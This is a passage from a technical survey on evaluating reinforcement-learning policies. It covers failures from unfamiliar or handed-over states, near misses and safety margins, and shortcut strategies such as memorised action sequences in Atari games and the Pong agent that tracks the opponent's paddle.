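- **Random actions:** The agent played normally, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then carried on.

For unreachable states, they built their own version of the game and edited the board before play began. They removed enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, filled in one to four of the 88 existing segments, or moved the player's starting position. (Edited games can also expose agents that rely on shortcuts, but here the question was whether an agent could cope with a slightly unusual board.)

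In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though this should make the level easier by completing part of the work. Of all the edits, filling in segments and moving the player hurt performance the most. The agent mostly stood still and often died without completing any segments.

Agents could still score well on some of these boards if they trained on them. Those trained with filled-in segments reached 77% of the original agent's normal score, and those trained with random starting positions reached 90%. The result for removing enemies is harder to interpret, because even an agent trained that way reached only 14%.

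The original agent's value estimates had small errors on its usual trajectories, about as often too high as too low, but in off-policy and unreachable states it always overestimated how much reward it would earn. The worst results came in states whose last-layer activations were least like those of the training states.

Training longer raised the normal score but slightly reduced performance on the edited boards. The best remedy was to begin each training episode with 50 random actions. The resulting agent outscored the original in every condition and earned almost twice as much reward from human starts and on the edited boards. *Explore-Go* (2024) develops this idea by having a separate agent explore for a random number of steps at the start of each episode before the main agent takes over.

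### Relay evaluation

Lan and colleagues turned the agent swap into a systematic test, relay evaluation, and ran it on a much larger scale. The test has four steps:

1. Train several agents independently on the same task.
2. Choose one as the "stranger", record 200 of its trajectories, and keep the 100 with the highest returns.
3. Pick five states from each of those trajectories, all at least 500 steps before the end.
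4. Start the test agent from each state and count a failure if the robot falls within 500 steps.

The researchers trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator (Humanoid, Walker2d, Ant and the one-legged Hopper). Each agent served as both a test agent and a stranger. To check that the states were controllable, they also had each stranger resume from its own states.

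| Robot | SAC: own states | SAC: strangers' states | TD3: own states | TD3: strangers' states | PPO: own states | PPO: strangers' states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.92% | 38.0% | 0.62% | 60.5% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 0.78% | 26.9% | 0.31% | 36.9% | 0.00% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.37% | 32.6% | 0.53% | 19.8% | 0.85% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.63% | 2.7% | 1.11% | 10.0% | 1.03% | 3.5% |

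The table gives average failure rates when the strangers and the test agent were trained with the same algorithm. Lan and colleagues also describe the 3.9% for PPO on Humanoid as its failure rate in regular testing. SAC on Humanoid failed 0.62% of the time from the normal start. Ant is the exception, with failure rates of about 2% to 10% across all pairs of algorithms, probably because a four-legged robot is hard to topple.

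A higher average return didn't mean fewer failures. The fourth algorithm, a version of PPO trained to withstand small changes to its observations, had the highest average return of the four on Humanoid, about 6,610 compared with 5,650 for SAC. But when it took over from SAC agents, it failed 65.1% of the time, compared with 38.0% for SAC itself. Training against altered observations evidently gave little protection from brittle regions, which also supports the distinction between the two.

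Lan and colleagues checked whether the simulator ended episodes too readily. They let Humanoid continue after a supposed fall and counted a run as a failure only if it earned less than 500 points, when about 2,800 was normal. SAC agents still failed from 30.6% of other SAC agents' states. About four-fifths of the failures came in the first 100 steps after the takeover.

The relay failure rate also depends on which strangers the agent takes over from. When the strangers were SAC agents trained with randomly chosen settings, SAC's failure rate on Humanoid fell from 38.0% to 16.6%. Lan and colleagues suggest that some of these strangers moved more slowly, which made them easier to take over from. The rate therefore doesn't estimate the share of all controllable states from which an agent fails, and because the test picks states at random from good trajectories, it may miss the worst states.

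Other researchers have taken starting states from an agent's own past. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents that move between rooms by placing an agent fine-tuned with reinforcement learning at ten random positions in every room its pretrained version had visited. This can show whether the agent lost the ability to start from elsewhere during fine-tuning. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) inserted misleading text into language models' reasoning on problems the models could solve. Of the 15 models they tested, the one with the best maths scores recovered only 33.4% of the time.

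### Posture and warning signs

Lan and colleagues saw a likely reason for the falls when they watched the Humanoid agents. Each SAC agent balanced by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, which differed between agents. An agent that takes over has to move the robot from the other agent's posture into its own without toppling it, and ordinary training gives it little practice at this. A two-dimensional map of six agents' states also showed almost no overlap, even between agents trained by the same algorithm. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the failures are better evidence than the map.

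An agent might be able to detect from its own value estimates that it is likely to fail. SAC trains a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the future discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. On Humanoid, when SAC agents took over from other SAC agents, the average estimate was 103 in states from which they went on to fail and 305 in states from which they succeeded. In states they had reached themselves, it was 590. The estimates vary widely around these averages, so a single estimate could easily mislead. On Hopper the difference almost disappears, with averages of 337 for failures and 355 for successes.

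A high value estimate is little reassurance, even though a low one is a useful warning on some robots. The Amidar agent's value estimates were too high in exactly the situations where it played worst. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise found value estimates highly unreliable in states with unfamiliar combinations of objects, and its tests included driving on a roundabout.

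### Training from old states

Lan and colleagues used the Q-value signal in a training method called Self-Trajectory Augmentation. During training, the program saves states from which the agent earned good rewards over the next 50 steps, and about 90% of new episodes begin from a saved state. To choose that state, the program draws five candidates and picks the one with the lowest Q-value, which should be a state that the agent once handled well but now finds unfamiliar. These episodes last only 100 steps because most failures come soon after a takeover.

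On Humanoid, this cut SAC's failure rate from 38.0% to 5.8% when it took over from ordinary SAC agents, and from 83.8% to 25.2% when it took over from the hardened PPO agents. On Humanoid and Walker2d, failures fell more than threefold with every kind of stranger. On Hopper, they fell by a factor of between 2.3 and 3.3. Average return from the normal start was slightly higher than before on all three robots. (The method wasn't tried on Ant in this comparison.)

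When the program chose saved states at random instead of choosing low-value ones, the failure rate on Humanoid was 19.7% rather than 5.8%. The agents still ran in a single posture after this training, so they seem to have learned to return to their own gait rather than to run in many different ways.

The published results may be slightly too favorable, because one setting was chosen separately for each robot, apparently by comparing failure rates against the same strangers used in the final test. On Hopper, the chosen value gave a failure rate of 9.8% against SAC strangers, while a different value gave 23.2%.

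A more obvious approach is to start training episodes from other agents' states. With 16 pretrained agents, this reduced the failure rate on Humanoid to 13.2%, but training took about 17 times as long. With only one pretrained agent, the failure rate was 55.7%, higher than with none, perhaps because the learner adapted too closely to that agent's trajectories.

### Whether unvisited states matter

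The main objection is that expected return should give no weight to states a policy never visits, because failing there has no consequences. On this view, relay evaluation penalizes an agent for failing in situations it will never face.

The argument is valid as long as the policy visits the same states in deployment as in testing. However, it may reach different states if another controller hands over to it partway through, a disturbance pushes it off course, or its own small errors add up.

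A policy that takes over partway through a task can't choose the state it starts from. Lan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that takes over from a human mid-journey and can't choose the car's speed or position at that moment. The same problem can arise when a single robot switches between policies. In *RPG*, Xin, Bao and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a humanoid to punch, jump, kick and swing a sword, with a separate policy for each skill. When they switched abruptly from one policy to another, the robot completed the change without falling in only 5% to 65% of trials, depending on the pair. Switching from a jump to a kick was the hardest, and even switching from one jump to another worked only 25% of the time.

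Xin and colleagues then trained the policies with random interruptions, so that each had to start from wherever another had left the robot, and added a network that blends their actions. Success rates rose to between 70% and 95%. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, and the rates don't separate the effect of the training from that of the blending.

Guan and Li tested a driving policy on 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs. The policy crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of them. They then trained an add-on that corrects the policy's output only when the car seems to be outside the policy's feasible set but still recoverable. The corrected policy stayed safe in 117 of the 244 scenarios, so in nearly half of its failures the original policy had missed a safe alternative. The other 127 may include both unavoidable failures and failures that a better correction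 could have prevented.

With the add-on, the car stayed safe in 99.1% of the scenarios that the original policy had already handled, compared with 59.5% after retraining the whole policy on its failures. Guan and Li prove that their method guarantees safety when the feasible and recoverable sets are known exactly. In practice, neural networks estimate those sets, and 13 previously safe scenarios became unsafe.

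A policy that does well from the standard starting pose can fail much more often from a different one. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a robot policy completed 96.75% of the standard tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop jobs, but only 60.77% when the arm's initial joint angles were shifted at random, using starts from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). Some humanoids now cope with much larger disturbances. In *ReLoco* (2026), researchers tried 47 times to make a real humanoid robot fall. In 34 attempts, the robot fell and kept running its policy, and it got up every time. In eight others, its hardware protection shut it down, so those attempts don't show whether the policy could have recovered.

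A policy can drift into states from which it fails without any outside interference. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected states in which a simulated robot had already gone wrong, for example by losing its grip on an object, and had other policies continue from there. On LIBERO, the policy UnifoLM succeeded 98.83% of the time from the normal start but only 48.00% from these states. Another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, did worse from the normal start, at 94.17%, but better from these states, at 64.40%.

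Li and colleagues kept only states from which a group of reference policies succeeded in 10% to 90% of trials, so these recovery rates don't represent all the states a policy might reach. In RoboTwin, a second simulator, policies that retried from states where they had gone wrong succeeded 15% to 20% of the time. The best alternative policy succeeded from 58% to 70% of the same states, so recovery was possible from most of them. Selection partly explains the lower figures, because the states came from runs in which the retrying policies had failed.

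The problem isn't unique to reinforcement learning, since most of the robot policies in *RoboRecover* learned mainly from demonstrations. It may even be worse for policies that imitate. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) explains that expert drivers rarely come close to breaking a rule, so a policy trained on their logs has no examples of how to recover. The usual remedy is to alter the recorded trajectories to include mistakes. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that robot policies fine-tuned with PPO did better than imitation-trained ones when the starting positions changed or an object moved partway through a task.

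Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, though. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a policy's success rate from 30.0% to 79.3% on a task with a mug and plates. When two objects swapped starting positions, success was 0% both before and after the training, and the same happened on all five tasks tested. One possible reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues varied the objects' positions during training.

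Drift is also the weakest of the three replies. If the policy drifts as often in testing as in deployment, its average return already reflects the harm. UnifoLM's recovery problem barely lowers its score on ordinary LIBERO tasks because UnifoLM seldom goes wrong there. Average return hides drift when deployment gives it more time to build up than testing did. The simulated humanoid, for example, looked much worse when the test was ten times as long.

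Evaluators can measure how far a policy can drift and still recover. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) proposes starting a simulated car at increasing distances and angles from the centre of its lane, up to about 3 metres and 30 degrees, and plotting how often and how quickly it recovers. The plot would show where recovery starts to become unreliable, and an engineer could compare that point with the deviations expected on real roads.

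A policy's failures from certain states don't affect its performance if nothing can put it into those states. The original Amidar never starts a game with line segments already filled in, so the agent's collapse on those boards is useful evidence of what it learned but has no effect on its score. The same is true of a factory arm that always starts in the same position, works behind a barrier, and shuts down if anything interferes with it. A policy can also do well from unfamiliar states. In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025), PPO agents on Ant reached their goals 96.75% of the time from combinations of start and goal that they had never seen in training.

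How much these failures matter depends on how often the policy will face these states. The Humanoid PPO agents had a failure rate of 3.9% in ordinary running and 81.6% after a takeover. If real takeovers are about as difficult as those in the relay test, and one episode in 1,000 begins with one, the overall failure rate rises only to about 4.0%. If one in ten does, it triples to about 11.7%.

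## Trajectories that nearly fail

A policy can also nearly fail on routine trajectories from its usual starting states. Suppose a delivery robot passes 500 people at one metre and one person at two centimetres. If the reward penalises only contact, the near miss does not affect the return.

Return adds up a whole episode, whereas how close the robot came to failing depends on its worst moment. If $m(s_t)$ is the margin at step $t$, the margin of the trajectory $\tau$ is

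$$m(\tau)=\min_t m(s_t)$$

A near miss has a normal return and a margin between zero and some threshold, which the evaluator has to choose. (Because this is a minimum, it tends to shrink as the number of runs grows, so a fair comparison gives every policy the same number.)

### Margins in states, actions and parameters

The most familiar margins measure how far the agent's state is from a failure, and the simplest is distance to the nearest obstacle. Time to collision, a standard measure in road safety, is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 20 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. A car following 5 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, although it is much closer by distance.

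Some requirements involve the order or timing of events, and engineers write these in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "always stay at least 2 metres from people". The robustness value of a trajectory is the amount by which it satisfies the rule. For this rule, with $d_t$ as the distance to the nearest person, it is

$$\rho=\min_t\,(d_t-2)$$

Under a rule to keep a distance of at least 2 metres, a robot whose closest approach was 2.3 metres has a robustness of 0.3. One that came within 1.5 metres has a robustness of −0.5, which means it broke the rule. For a rule such as "get within 1 metre of the charger at some point", the formula takes the maximum over time instead of the minimum, because arriving once is enough. When a rule joins two requirements with "and", its robustness is the smaller of their two values. If one is in metres and the other in seconds, someone has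 to decide how many seconds should count as much as a metre.

A margin can also be the number of wrong actions a policy could take without failing. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with Pong, Atari's table tennis game. A mistake may lose the point when the policy is about to meet the ball with the edge of its paddle, but it can still return the ball after a mistake if it was going to use the centre.

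Finally, the policy may have a margin in its parameters, which is the size of the smallest change to its neural network that would make it fail. This margin matters most when the policy keeps training after the evaluation.

### The path beside the cliff

CliffWalking is small enough to calculate how return and margin can rank policies differently. The textbook grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

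The shortest route goes up one row, along the edge and down to the goal. It takes $1+11+1=13$ steps, for a return of −13. Going along the top row takes $3+11+3=17$ steps, for a return of −17.

Now suppose that random actions replace 10% of the agent's choices, with each of the four directions equally likely. Beside the cliff, the chance of stepping down is $0.1\times0.25=0.025$ per step. The agent takes ten steps there, so its chance of falling on the way is

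$$1-0.975^{10}\approx0.22$$

| Path | Return without noise | Downward slips needed to fall | Chance of falling during the crossing, with 10% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | −13 | 1 | about 22% |
| Middle row | −15 | 2 | about 0.7% |
| Top row | −17 | 3 | about 0.02% |

The last column assumes that an agent on the middle or top row moves back up as soon as it slips. It leaves out the start, where the cliff is one step to the right whichever path the agent takes.

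In a test without noise, the most fragile path has the highest return and the least fragile has the lowest. With noise, the most fragile path has a 22% chance of losing 100 points, which lowers its average return by about 22 points, while the detour along the top row lowers the return by only 4. The middle row has less margin than the top row but a slightly higher average return, because it is two steps shorter and its falls lower the average by less than a point.

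Training can also favour thin safety margins. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates its value estimates as though the agent will always take the best action from then on, so it learns the path along the edge. During training, the agent sometimes acts at random to explore, and it occasionally falls. Sarsa, a related algorithm, bases its estimates on the actions the agent actually takes, including the random ones, and learns a longer, safer path. Sarsa earns more reward during training, but the path Q-learning learns would earn more in a test without random actions.

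### How many wrong actions a policy can absorb

In Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, the margin in actions starts from a quantity called true criticality. This is the average loss of reward if random actions replace the policy's own for $n$ steps, starting at time $t$:

$$c(t,n;\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

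Here $R_\gamma$ is the discounted reward from time $t$ on, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy $\pi$ with those $n$ actions randomised. In CliffWalking without discounting, a single random action halfway along the edge lowers the return by about 28 points on average, because one direction in four leads over the cliff. In the top row, the drop is about 1 point.

Larger environments require simulation, which takes four steps:

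1. Run the policy to time $t$ and save the state.
2. Let the policy continue for $h$ steps, and record the discounted reward.
3. Return to the saved state, take $n$ random actions, let the policy carry on, and record the reward again. Repeat this many times.
4. Subtract the average reward in step 3 from the reward in step 2.

Stopping after $h$ steps leaves out roughly $\gamma^h$ of the difference. With $\gamma=0.99$, that share falls below 1% after 459 steps. Grushin and colleagues repeated the random runs until they were 95% confident that their estimate was within 0.2 points of the true average.

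All this simulation is too slow for an agent that has to act immediately, so the experiments also used a proxy, a number that is faster to compute and tends to rise with true criticality. The proxy was the gap between the agent's highest and lowest estimates across the available actions. These estimates were Q-values for agents trained with APE-X, a relative of DQN, and the logarithms of action probabilities for agents trained with A3C, which learns those probabilities directly. A wide gap suggests that the choice of action matters. In CliffWalking, correct Q-values differ by more than 100 points beside the cliff and by only 2 in the top row.

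To connect the proxy to true criticality, Grushin and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes and measured both quantities at one moment in each. Most moments in a game have low proxy values, so they chose half the moments at random and the other half to cover the full range. Then, for each proxy value and each number of random actions $n$ up to 32, they estimated an upper bound on true criticality that would hold 95% of the time. The safety margin is the largest $n$ for which this bound stays within a tolerance for loss that the user sets. An agent can look up the margin instantly as it plays.

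The 95% levels were fairly accurate. On moments held back for testing, true criticality stayed below them in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the algorithm and $n$. The proxy was less reliable. One Pong agent scored between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, but its network appeared to underestimate true criticality over a middle range of proxy values.

The researchers then tested whether safety margins shrink before a real failure in Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemies. The table shows the average safety margin over 100 games, with a tolerance of one point of discounted reward.

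| Agent | Whole game | Four steps before losing the ship | One step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| A3C | 9.2 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

The safety margins of both A3C and APE-X fell before a loss, but APE-X's was still almost normal four steps before, so it gave very little warning. Just before the loss, the proxy value was among the highest 5%, which correspond to the smallest 5% of safety margins, in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. If the proxy were useless, the share would be 5%.

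Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising only 5% of A3C's decisions could potentially prevent roughly half of its losses. The 47% figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it concerns the moment just before a loss. A human supervisor would need time to react, and by then there might be no action that saves the ship. No one took over from the agent in these experiments, so we don't know how many losses supervision would prevent.

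True criticality can also be low when the policy is about to fail. It compares random actions with the policy's own, so if the policy is about to steer into a wall, random steering does no worse, and criticality is as low as it is on an empty road. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the proxy usually remains high before such mistakes, because the network has learned from similar situations that the choice of action matters. The Beamrider results partly support this argument.

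### How small a change to the network causes a fall

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, studied the margin in parameters using simulated robots. The policies and physics were deterministic and the robot always started in the same state, so each policy had only one return. They then measured how that return varied after one more training update, which gives the post-update return distribution. Jabs and colleagues later did the same for PPO and its variant.

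Rahn and colleagues summarised the bad outcomes with the left-tail probability. This is the chance that the return $Y$ after an update is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of its most common value, the mode:

$$\mathrm{LTP}_\alpha(Y)=P\big(0\le Y<\alpha\cdot\mathrm{mode}(Y)\big)$$

They set $\alpha$ to one half. Suppose one policy returns 3,800 after every update, while another returns 4,000 after 95% of updates and 0 after the rest. Both average 3,800, but their left-tail probabilities are 0 and 5%. The mode is a better reference point than the mean here because a few disastrous updates lower the mean without changing the usual return.

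The main experiment covered TD3, SAC and PPO. For each algorithm, the researchers took ten snapshots from each of 20 training runs, for 600 policies in all. They updated each policy in 1,000 different ways and ran every updated version for 1,000 steps. Policies with similar mean returns had very different standard deviations and left-tail probabilities. For many of them, up to roughly 10% of updates led to unexpectedly poor returns.

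Two SAC policies for Hopper, the one-legged robot, had similar returns. One hopped upright, and its returns after an update stayed close to their mean. The other had a curved, unstable gait that was sometimes faster, and the distribution of its returns after an update had a thick tail of failures.

To find out how these failures happen, Rahn and colleagues chose TD3 policies with a left-tail probability above zero. For each one, they compared two updated versions, one that succeeded and one that failed. In nearly every pair, both robots collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one suddenly misstepped. On the two-legged Walker2D, this ended the episode. HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, so the robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, although it sometimes recovered. The robot's gait was already so close to failing that a slight change in its actions could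 cause a failure, even though the update hadn't made it worse at walking in general.

A fragile policy may have a steadier one nearby. Averaging the parameters of two policies in different proportions produces a straight path of intermediate policies. In experiments, returns often collapsed along paths between policies from different training runs, but almost never along paths between policies from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated the two. Some of these paths led from a fragile policy to a stable one with a similar return.

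Rahn and colleagues also tried to find such paths without knowing the destination. Before accepting a TD3 update, their method tests how the updated policy would respond to further updates. It rejects the update if the average of the worst results (their CVaR) falls too far below that of the current policy. After 40 gradient steps, the method had lowered the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 did. It requires many extra rollouts for every proposed update, so it is practical mainly in simulation.

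Sensitivity to small parameter changes does no direct harm if the policy stays fixed after testing. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies with heavy tails may also be less robust to other disturbances, such as the differences between a simulator and a real robot. The sudden missteps make this plausible, but their experiments changed only the policy's parameters.

A policy can also tolerate sizable changes to its parameters but fail after a small change in its actions. In CliffWalking, an agent on the edge path with accurate Q-values rates stepping into the cliff more than 100 points below stepping forward. A small error in these estimates won't make it choose the cliff, but one accidental step could still take it over the edge.

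### When running close to the limit is right

A thin margin can be a result of skill, so treating every one as a flaw would penalise some good policies. A racing driver takes corners near the limit of the tyres' grip because that is the fastest way round. Similarly, Hopper's fragile gait was sometimes the faster one, and the edge path in CliffWalking is the best if the agent never slips.

The objection is correct about margins considered alone, because how dangerous a margin is depends on the disturbances the policy will face. Suppose a robot arm passes 10 cm from a glass and its position error follows a normal distribution. If the standard deviation of the error is 2 cm, the chance that the arm reaches the glass on a given pass is less than one in a million. If it is 8 cm, the chance is about 11%. In CliffWalking, the edge path has the highest expected return of the three only if less than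 about 0.8% of actions are random.

If the reward includes the full cost of a failure and the test includes realistic disturbances, average return already reflects this trade-off. In a CliffWalking test with 10% random actions, the edge path would correctly rank last. Margins add information when the test has milder disturbances than deployment, or when failures are too rare to appear in the test.

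Near misses are more common than failures, so they can provide evidence sooner. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with a DQN agent that merges onto a motorway. Collisions were too rare in short simulations to measure changes in safety, so the experiments counted the times when another vehicle came closer than a set distance. Closeness can also guide a deliberate search for failures, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023), which studies a mobile robot and a factory worker. But counting near misses is a good substitute for counting failures only if policies with more near misses go on to fail more often.

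### Whether near misses predict failures

The most direct recent test on robots used programs written by a language model, not policies trained by reinforcement learning. *MARGIN* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave each program 1,000 control steps to complete a task with a simulated robot. It ran each program in 15 development scenes and defined the program's margin as the share of steps left over in its slowest successful run. One program succeeded in all 15 scenes but had only 10 steps left in its slowest run, a margin of 1%. It then failed in 5 of 30 new scenes.

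The researchers tested 72 programs with perfect development scores on LIBERO-Pro, a set of altered tabletop tasks. Programs with margins below 25% failed in 4.00% of new scenes, compared with 1.35% for the others, a ratio of 2.97, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 7.85. When one program in a pair later failed and the other didn't, the margin could be used to pick out the failing one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure fell to 69% within groups of similar tasks, so the margin probably predicts failure partly because it is lower on harder kinds of task. On a second benchmark with 90 programs, the figure was 70%.

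Some of this is true almost by definition, because a program that runs out of steps fails. Duan and colleagues also had the language model revise the programs with thin margins to make them faster, which is a more revealing test. In the first round, failures after 950 or more steps fell from 3.3% of episodes to 0.8%, but other failures, in which the task was left incomplete, rose from 2.7% to 4.4%. Overall success rose from 94.0% to 94.8%, which could be chance, and the result of a second round was similarly unclear. A thin time margin was a useful warning sign, but widening it did not clearly make the programs more reliable.

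Road safety researchers have studied the question for decades, mostly with human drivers. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) uses hard-braking events, which phones and cars can record automatically, as its near misses. Road segments in California and Virginia with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes, even after adjusting for factors such as road type and the presence of ramps. Braking events appeared on 18 times as many segments as crashes did. However, the crash records covered the previous ten years and the braking data came from September 2025, so the study found an association but did not forecast crashes. The estimated effect was more than ten times as large in Virginia as in California, so a conversion from braking to crashes that worked in one state could be badly wrong in the other.

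Severity matters as well as frequency. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 near-crashes from a large study of everyday driving by hand and compared them with real crashes. It concluded that near-crashes are useful for modelling high- and moderate-severity events, but that extreme crashes need further work.

University of Michigan's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training an automated vehicle on simulation data that made better use of near misses alongside outright failures improved its safety performance by 90%, as demonstrated at a test track. This suggests that near misses contain useful information about danger, but it doesn't show how many to expect per crash.

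Estimating crash risk from near misses is difficult because most near misses end safely. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that drivers resolve countless encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision, and that researchers agree on a dangerous threshold only at very low values. It concludes that measures like time to collision are reliable for ranking the severity of events but not for estimating the absolute risk of a crash.

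Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with rare events, offers a way to estimate that risk. The analyst fits a curve to the closest encounters and extends it to the point of collision. In one common version, the probability that an encounter goes at least a distance $x$ beyond the near-miss threshold is

$$P(X>x)=\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. Suppose a near miss is any gap of less than 1 metre, so a collision means going a full metre beyond the threshold, and let $\sigma=0.2$. If $\xi=0.2$, about 3.1% of near misses become collisions. As $\xi$ approaches 0, the formula becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$ and the figure is 0.7%. If $\xi=-0.2$, collisions are impossible. A modest set of near misses may not contain enough extreme cases to tell these three curves apart.

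Field data gives the method some support. Åsljung's *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* compared the method's estimates with crash statistics after a field test of 250,000 km and found them reasonable for rear-end collisions. Other applications have lacked such a direct check. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used sensor data from Waymo's automated cars to estimate crash risk, but had no definitive record of crashes in the study area. It instead tested whether its model could predict the number of near misses at different levels of severity. A model that predicts near misses well could still be wrong about crashes, which lie further out in the tail.

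The results also depend on how the analyst measures closeness. Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that this choice significantly affected what the same kind of data implied about collisions. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, the measure that worked best was related to the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable. That point depends on speed, braking and the room left to steer, as well as distance. A reinforcement learning policy may reach an earlier point at which it can no longer avoid the collision, although another policy still could.

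## High scores reached by shortcuts and memorised sequences

Some policies earn a high return from every ordinary starting state, with plenty of margin, for a reason that holds only in the test setting. This is one form of degenerate convergence. (The other, in which training keeps only a narrow part of the useful behaviour, mostly concerns language models.)

Suppose a robot has to deliver parcels to an office with a blue door. During training, the office is always at the end of the same corridor and a lamp always hangs over the door. The robot could deliver every parcel without learning to look for a blue door, in at least three ways:

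- **Memorised sequence:** It rolls forward 200 steps and turns left, whatever its camera shows.
- **Correlated cue:** It steers towards the lamp.
- **Different goal:** It makes for the end of the corridor, skilfully avoiding people and furniture on the way.

The average return is perfect in each case, and the reward of one point per delivered parcel is correct. The flaws would show only if the building changed. The robot with the memorised sequence turns into a wall if the floor is slippery. The robot that depends on the lamp gets lost if the lamp is switched off. The robot with the wrong goal rolls past the office if the office moves halfway down the corridor.

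A cue can be hard to distinguish from a goal, since reaching the lamp could itself count as a goal. When the coincidence ends, though, a policy that has lost its cue usually does badly at everything, while a policy with a different goal still acts competently but ends up in the wrong place.

### Replaying the same moves

The Atari console had no source of randomness, and neither did the early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers use to test agents on Atari games. Each game always began in the same state, and the same moves always had the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that an agent could therefore score highly by memorising a good sequence of actions instead of learning to make decisions in a variety of situations.

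A program called the Brute tries out sequences of actions, records their scores, and replays the best one. It doesn't need to recognise anything on the screen, because in a deterministic game the same sequence of actions always earns the same score. In a comparison with learning agents, the Brute had the best score on 45 of 55 games.

More test episodes would not have exposed the Brute's reliance on a memorised sequence, because it gets the same score every time. Its returns have a standard deviation of zero and its worst tenth of episodes is as good as its best, so it is ideal by every measure of risk computed from returns.

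Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions as a remedy. At each step, with a fixed probability, usually 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. An agent that reacts to the screen can correct for the delay, but a fixed sequence falls out of step with the game. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them take effect on time is $0.75^{20}\approx0.3\%$. The Brute's scores collapse with sticky actions.

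Sticky actions have since become a common setting in Atari research. They lower the scores of policies that ignore the screen, but a policy that reacts to the wrong thing on the screen can still score well.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong has turned out to be a good example of this. In 2018, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, examined an agent that beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. They wanted to know which parts of the screen mattered to the agent, so they blurred one small patch at a time and measured how much its output changed:

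$$S(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of images up to time $t$, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the latest image blurred around the point $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ gives the numbers from which the network calculates its action probabilities. A map of these scores is called a saliency map.

While the ball was approaching, the agent attended to very little except its own paddle, and hardly at all to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of actions, and that it had overfitted to this opponent. The saliency map alone doesn't establish that, because the blur used to make it affected only the latest image. The network had a memory of earlier images, so the agent may already have predicted the ball's path.

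Their second experiment shows more clearly how a shortcut can escape notice. They trained networks to imitate an expert player in three games, and added pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely move. Control networks saw random values in those pixels. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 48% thought the agent with the hints had the more robust strategy and 35% chose the control. After they saw the saliency maps, 26% chose the agent with the hints and 58% the control.

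In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a shortcut in Pong by building agents whose decisions a person can read. The agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

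A policy can use the opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball because the game moves that paddle to follow the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the researchers found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

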